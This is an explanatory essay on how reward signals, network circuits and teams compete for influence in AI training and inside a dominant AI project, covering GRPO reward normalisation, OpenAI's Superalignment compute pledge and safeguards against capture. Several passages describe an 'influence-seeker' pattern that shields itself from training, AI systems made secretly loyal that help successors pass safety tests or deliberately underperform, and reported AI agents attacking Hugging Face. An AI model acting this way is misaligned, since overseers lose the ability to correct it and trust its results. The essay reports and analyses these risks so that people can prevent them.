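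In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries answers, a scoring program gives each one a *reward*, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. The key resource is the training signal, which determines how strongly and in which direction each answer changes the weights.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. For example, a model might write four translations, each earning 0 or 2 points for accuracy and 0 or 10 for readability.

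| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Signal from the total | Signal if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and readable | 2 | 10 | 12 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Accurate but hard to read | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong but readable | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong and hard to read | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | −2 |

GRPO makes the wrong but readable translation more likely and the accurate but difficult one less likely, even if the developer cares equally about both qualities. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. In the example, the standard deviations are 1 for accuracy, 5 for readability and √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 for the total, so the correlation with the signal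 is 0.20 for accuracy and 0.98 for readability. Dividing by 5.1 doesn't correct the imbalance, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, as in the last column of the table, where both correlations are 0.71.

One experiment used GRPO to train a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After training, 68.7 percent of the model's translations weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7 percent before. When training instead normalised the two rewards separately, the figure was 5.6 percent. In a similar experiment with Japanese, a GRPO-trained model wrote a simple English sentence instead of a translation and scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

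A large penalty for answers in the wrong language worked even better on this measure, reducing the share of non-Chinese answers to 1.2 percent with GRPO and 0.6 percent with separate normalisation. A GPT model acting as judge rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the original model's only 33.2 percent of the time when training did not include the penalty, and 71.5 percent of the time when it did. So once developers know what is going wrong, they may be able to fix it by changing the reward.

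Developers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a problem when one reward matters more than another, as safety may matter more than style. Rewards can also conflict. In another experiment, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. Normalising the rewards separately left a Llama model's scores on both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result, but a developer who had paid for training to improve the model might disagree.

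Separate normalisation also doesn't stop an easy reward from dominating early training. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced a version of separate normalisation, also called GDPO. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under both GRPO and GDPO, a small DeepSeek model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more under GDPO.

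Reducing the weight of the length reward had surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a larger DeepSeek model, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. An easy goal may need only a small reward, in which case reducing the weight somewhat doesn't change how the model behaves after training.

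Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model, and most of its answers were short enough. The developer has to know which goal is more important and be able to score it, because the condition depends on a program that can tell whether an answer is correct.

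A reward that wins this contest then loses its advantage. When every answer in a group is short enough, all of them get the same length reward, so it contributes nothing to the signal. Only correctness then affects the signal, which may partly explain why correctness recovered. An owner's revenue, by contrast, can fund further growth.

But a very hard goal can have little influence on training because the model rarely achieves it. If a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 answers, the number Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, will contain no successes about 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶). Every answer in such a group gets the same score for that task, so the task doesn't affect what the model learns from the group, however the developer normalises the rewards.

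### Which part of the network decides the answer

Hu also suggested that parts of one network compete for influence on its output. An early example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to answer new examples correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a contest between two circuits, or groups of weights that work together. One memorises answers and the other computes the general rule. The general circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. (This is the same Rohin Shah who debated homogeneity with Hubinger.)

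Varma and colleagues propose that memorising becomes less efficient as the number of training examples grows, while the general rule stays equally efficient. As an invented example, suppose memorising uses one unit of weight for every ten examples and the rule always uses 50 units. The rule then uses less weight than memorising only if there are more than 500 examples. This suggests that a network that has learned the rule could lose it if training continued on too few examples. Varma and colleagues predicted and then observed such a reversal, in which accuracy on new examples fell from perfect to low.

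Which circuit wins here depends on efficiency and the amount of data, and the circuits could in principle be separate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer network to label handwritten characters and found two strategies that share some of the same circuitry. In each exercise, the network saw two labeled characters, then had to label a third of the same kind as one of them.

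The network can solve this by *in-context learning*, finding the matching character in the exercise and copying its label. It can also remember from training which label belongs to the third character, find that label in the exercise and copy it. Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to tell these strategies apart. A network that learns in context gives the character's new label, while one that relies on memory gives the old one.

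In-context learning dominated early in training. It then coexisted with memory from about 3 million to 20 million exercises, until memory took over completely. Singh and colleagues traced the change to the first layer. At first this layer connected each label to the character before it, which in-context learning requires, and later it processed each label by itself. Under both strategies, the second layer found a label and copied it to the output. Earlier versions of the network behaved almost the same when Singh and colleagues gave them the second layer from the end of training, except for versions from a short period at the start.

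The strategies therefore competed for the first layer but cooperated through the second. In-context learning couldn't develop quickly without the slower strategy that later replaced it, because the slower one was helping to build the second layer. The strategies resemble two firms that share a supplier, except that the firms would have separate staff and accounts, while the strategies are two uses of largely the same weights.

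The training data determined which strategy survived. Singh and colleagues usually showed the network two different drawings of the same character, one with its label and one without. When they used the same drawing both times, in-context learning persisted. A developer may therefore be able to preserve a strategy by changing the data, without finding the circuit that carries it out.

Some researchers worry that part of a network could steer training in its own favour, though this is speculative. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an "influence-seeker", a pattern of thought inside an AI that aims to keep influencing the AI's behaviour. It would do whatever made it more likely to survive training, even if that meant getting less reward. The essay suggests that developers might accidentally produce such a pattern if they repeatedly trained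 away more obvious misbehaviour and left only what they couldn't detect.

A pattern inside a model might be able to protect itself during reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it has written itself. If the pattern kept the model from ever trying certain answers, training could not reward them. This would be harder in training on fixed examples, since the gradient changes whichever weights would lower the loss, including those that make up the pattern. In the small network, in-context learning controlled the output for a while and then disappeared, with no sign of self-protection. But that network was far too simple to plan, so it is weak evidence about a model that could. Redwood Research itself considers it far from certain that AI systems will develop motives of this general kind.

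### One result, many copies

These contests don't require rival projects or intentions, so they occur even when one project dominates. In a homogeneous takeoff, much more depends on the outcome of a single contest. As with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's single winner, copying one model doesn't change the expected share of safe systems, but it means that either all of them are safe or none are. If a random start leads to an unsafe policy 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, there is an 80 percent chance that every copy is unsafe.

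A developer without close rivals has more time to train several models and compare them before choosing one to copy. In this example, ten independent attempts would produce at least one safe model about 89 percent of the time, but the developer would still have to recognise it. Repeated attempts also help less if the outcome depends on the data or the original model rather than on a random start. Emergent misalignment seems to depend heavily on the data and the original model.

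The reward experiments support part of Hubinger's claim that training makes AI better at some goals than at others. They show that an easy or highly variable reward can crowd out another, at least for a while, even when the developer wants both. However, the models were small. A program could also score every goal, so the experiments compare easy goals with hard ones rather than measurable goals with unmeasurable ones. Better normalisation can't help with a goal that nobody can score, because it has no reward to normalise.

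## Who gets the compute inside a dominant project

In Hubinger's example, Sundar Pichai decides how Google divides its resources between his own goals. In a real company, many people share in that decision, and most of them run teams that gain or lose by it. The sales department wants more customers, the safety researchers want more experiments, and each team's AI agents pursue that team's aims. The teams and their agents keep competing for resources even if the company has no rivals.

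### Why compute becomes the key resource

A company that depends on people has to recruit and keep them. It can't quickly turn a lawyer into a chip designer, and employees who dislike a plan can argue, work slowly or resign. When AI does most of the work, the same chips can run a negotiator in the morning and a safety researcher in the afternoon, so what a team can do depends mostly on how many chips it has. New chips take time to make and install, so in the short term one team can gain compute only if another loses it.

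Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI, each working day and night, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Compute would still be scarce, because AI researchers need it for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid progress, expects the leading company to use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers, compared with 35 percent for experiments and 20 percent for generating training data.

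A team also needs access to the best model and permission to act on what it finds. In most companies, though, the senior people who grant these things also have a large say in who gets compute.

### How one team grows at another's expense

Suppose a project has 100 units of compute and gives half to a product team and half to a safety team. Every quarter, the managers divide the next quarter's compute in proportion to the results they can measure. The product team gets 1.2 measurable results from each unit and the safety team gets 1. After n quarters, the ratio between their shares is

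product ÷ safety = 1.2ⁿ.

After a year the product team has 67 units of compute and the safety team has 33. After three years they have 90 and 10. This can happen even if the managers don't dislike safety, because they are only rewarding results. Pichai's two budgets both grew, but here the total is fixed, so the safety team loses compute in absolute terms.

If the project's total compute grew fast enough, the safety team would have more to work with even as its share fell. That might be enough to study a fixed question, such as whether a certain training method is safe, but not for work that grows with the project, such as checking everything its AI agents do.

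Diminishing returns can stop the decline while the safety team still has much of the compute if the teams differ only slightly in productivity, but the team can still lose almost all of it if its results are much harder to see. If each team's results rise only with the square root of its compute, the ratio settles at 1.2² = 1.44 and the safety team keeps 41 units. If managers can also see only a tenth of what the safety team achieves, the ratio settles at 12² = 144 and the team keeps less than one unit.

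### How laboratories divide their compute now

No AI laboratory is dominant today, and laboratories seldom publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on running models for users. Epoch based this estimate on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. Those documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

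Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu also find a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Most research compute therefore goes to work that isn't yet tied to a product, where managers have most freedom to favour one team over another. The estimates don't separate safety research from other work.

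AI laboratories within larger companies also compete with other departments for compute. Epoch AI's first guess is that about half of Google's compute goes to Google DeepMind and about half of Meta's goes to its AI laboratory. Cloud customers and content recommendation systems use much of the rest.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

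Independent reporting on what followed relies largely on anonymous sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but superiors routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

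According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, in which case other teams' safety work might count towards it.

Nobody defined the pledge, so it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, the share in the New Yorker's account would have been on schedule, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest, although it disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute.

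The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even full delivery would have been a shrinking share of the company's compute as it grew. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all uses in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If compute triples in a year, 20 percent of the old total is less than 7 percent of the new one.

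This looks like a team with hard-to-measure results losing compute to teams with products to launch, which fits Leike's description of the company's priorities. But office politics may explain some of it. Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. To the extent that politics caused the shortage, OpenAI could have treated the team the same way even without competitors.

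### Moves towards safety in 2026

The laboratories announced several shifts in the opposite direction in 2026. The figures come from the companies, even where journalists reported them. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company was also running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which increased the compute used for that work by about 20 percent. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

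At the end of August, Anthropic said it was lending 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In November, the company postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

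If these statements are accurate, companies in a close race can still move resources away from commercial goals. OpenAI did so after a publicly visible attack, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November. However, much of the effort is for security, which a company also needs to protect its trade secrets. Security is much easier to fund than, say, research into what a good society would want from AI. Neither company said what share of its staff or compute it had moved, so outsiders can't tell how much the balance has changed.

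### How a few people could capture the project

An unequal division of compute is one danger. Another is that a small group could take control of the whole project, and Forethought describes how AI might make this easier. Senior people already influence who gets compute, and could direct more of it to their own projects. Today they still need employees to do the work, and employees can refuse or tell the public. If AI replaces those employees, a leader might proceed as follows.

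1. The leader fills the project with AI systems that obey the leader. For example, managers might train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction and reject further ethical limits because they would reduce productivity.
2. The leader orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. This may not be illegal, so the AI engineer complies.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor and helps it get through safety tests.
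4. The army or the government adopts the AI, and the leader tells it to seize power.

Only the last two steps require the AI to hide anything. A leader could also openly demand unmonitored access to the best model, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows work down. A head of state could demand the same access, citing national security. Whoever gets it would have better strategic advice and stronger hacking tools than anyone who might object.

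All this assumes AI much more capable than today's, and methods for detecting secret loyalties may also improve. The leader also has to trust the AI. Forethought notes that if the AI systems that carried out a coup had been hiding aims of their own, they might then take power for themselves. It might be hard to say in that case who had taken control of whom. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. He argues that people trying to stop such a group usually don't need to know which of its members are in charge.

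Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one leading project. That project could become the main supplier of military AI, and it might be the only organisation with enough expertise to check that AI for secret loyalties. Dissatisfied staff and customers would have no comparable competitor to go to. If the project had a decisive strategic advantage, whoever captured the project would gain power over the rest of the world.

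Having several projects instead of one makes it less likely that insiders capture all of them, but more likely that they capture at least one. Suppose insiders have a one in ten chance of capturing any given project. With five equal and independent projects, the chance that they capture all five is 1 in 100,000, so some project will almost certainly remain to oppose them. But the chance that they capture at least one is 41 percent. If one captured project could overpower the other four, having five would be worse than having one. The argument against a single project therefore depends on the uncaptured projects being able to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for a multipolar outcome depends on the same condition.

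### The case for having no rivals

Dominance also has the large advantage of giving a project more time. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but six weeks is less than 6 percent of a two-year lead. A project that far ahead could also pay for monitoring without worrying that a competitor was saving money by skipping it.

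This matters most for hard-to-measure goals. A company in a race can't wait ten years to see whether an AI tutor makes children wiser. Nor can it try several ways of advising voters and ask them much later which they valued. A dominant project could do both, and reverse a policy that turned out badly. It could also accept slower growth to protect its neglected goals, as Pichai can when no rival reinvests everything.

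OpenAI's charter contained a version of this argument. Amodei, who worked there at the time, pressed for a clause he called "merge and assist". If another company came closer to safely building AI as capable as people, OpenAI would stop competing and give that company its resources. Tech Brew reports that when Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei discovered that the deal let Microsoft veto any such merger. This made it hard for OpenAI to bind itself to the commitment in its charter.

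The advantage also disappears if somebody makes the project's present course permanent before its mistakes are corrected. Forethought thinks the leaders of a coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve their goals. Lock-in could also happen without a coup, because an owner might sincerely believe that the present goals are right and train every later system to defend them. Suppose lock-in has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and finding a serious error takes ten years. The chance that the project can still correct the error by then is only 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Slowing down helps if it makes lock-in less likely each year, but not if it only gives the present leaders more time to entrench themselves.

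New rivals may also appear, and fear of them could keep a dominant project hurrying. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer could draw on existing compute. If most research spending goes to finding out what works, a follower who already knows can avoid much of that spending. The evidence for such savings is mixed. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. A leader afraid of being overtaken could try to stop others from building advanced AI, but that would require the kind of power that makes the capture of a project so dangerous.

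Unnoticed drift is a more basic problem, because the owner can have spare time and still not know where to look. In a competitive market, a company can sometimes learn that it has neglected something when customers leave for a competitor that hasn't. A dominant project doesn't get this warning. It could make its own comparisons, for example by letting several teams run the same service in different ways, but then it would have to fund teams whose methods looked inefficient.

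The objection about new rivals seems the easiest to answer, since a project with a long enough lead has time to see a challenger coming. A longer lead doesn't weaken the other two objections. Dominance lets a project correct its problems, but someone inside has to find them and have the power to fix them.

### Protecting neglected goals

An owner could give each goal a fixed budget that other teams can't take. The failure of OpenAI's pledge shows that this budget should be a share of current compute rather than past compute, on hardware as good as everyone else's, and that managers shouldn't be able to revise it every quarter. Defining what counts toward the budget is harder. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, it makes up a sixth of the total (20 ÷ 120). A laboratory that monitored everything and counted this as safety could therefore meet most of a 20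 percent pledge without doing any safety research.

How a company organises its teams also matters. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Researchers who work beside product teams may have more influence over what those teams build, but this makes it harder to see how much compute goes to safety. A fixed budget can also be wrong, because the owner's preferred division of compute changes as some goals become easier.

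Keeping some resources in reserve avoids this, because the owner can decide later which goal needs them. Money makes a better reserve than chips, which become outdated and earn nothing while idle. But somebody has to decide who may use the reserve. OpenAI's flex compute worked like a small reserve, and the Superalignment team seldom got any of it. A large reserve would also be one of the first things a group trying to capture the project would want to control.

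Before giving an AI authority over budgets, the owner could test it across many goals, as Hubinger's standard-deviation test requires, but goals like justice would still be hard to score. Capture would make the scores harder to interpret, since Forethought warns that a secretly loyal AI could perform badly on purpose for everyone except the person it serves. A low score for social good could then mean either that the AI can't help or that it won't. Testing also takes time. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News. That may be long enough to find some dangerous behaviour, but it is too short to learn how ten years of an AI's advice would affect a society.

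Better measures would make neglected goals easier to defend in a budget meeting. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is useful, but the number doesn't show how many issues remain or how serious they are. If managers allocated compute by this count, a team would gain more by finding a hundred trivial flaws than one deep one. Hiring outsiders to try to steal the model's weights would be a better test. Nobody has a comparable test for whether courts are fair or people are wise, and any new measure can become a target once compute depends on it. As a partial solution, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests using imperfect measures as warnings and tying budgets to them only loosely.

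### Letting other people see and decide

Compute would be harder to divert secretly if outsiders could see where it went. Forethought recommends that AI projects tell trusted people outside who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much compute. Without such a rule, researchers depend on disclosures that companies make for other reasons. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had to disclose their finances before selling shares to the public, and a dominant project with plenty of income might never need to sell shares.

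*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names four organisations that will work on OpenAI's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors will examine the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring, but this isn't an audit of how the company divides its compute. OpenAI also agreed to the assessments voluntarily, whereas Mathur reports that Amodei wants laws that would require independent testing and let regulators block even the internal training of a model. A regulator with weaker AI than the project's might still miss a hidden loyalty. And if an accurate audit showed that safety gets 3 percent of the compute, it wouldn't settle whether that is too little.

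Shared control goes further because it lets other people refuse. Forethought suggests setting up independent boards, requiring several people to approve access to models without safeguards, and keeping separate human teams for the different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all the work. Contracts could give governments a veto over dangerous projects, and companies could limit what governments do with the companies' AI.

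Such arrangements can become formalities. OpenAI's board was once independent enough to dismiss Altman, but he has since filled it with allies, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. OpenAI's main business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. But Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about harms. Sharing control can even protect the goals that already have the most compute. If every team can veto changes to the budget, for example, the largest team can block any cut to its share.

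Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some, such as contracts, can't be changed without another party's consent, and partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy. It adds that even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits as long as none of them knows who will end up in charge. That reason is weaker for a leader whose project is clearly ahead, so the best time to agree on shared control is before any project dominates.
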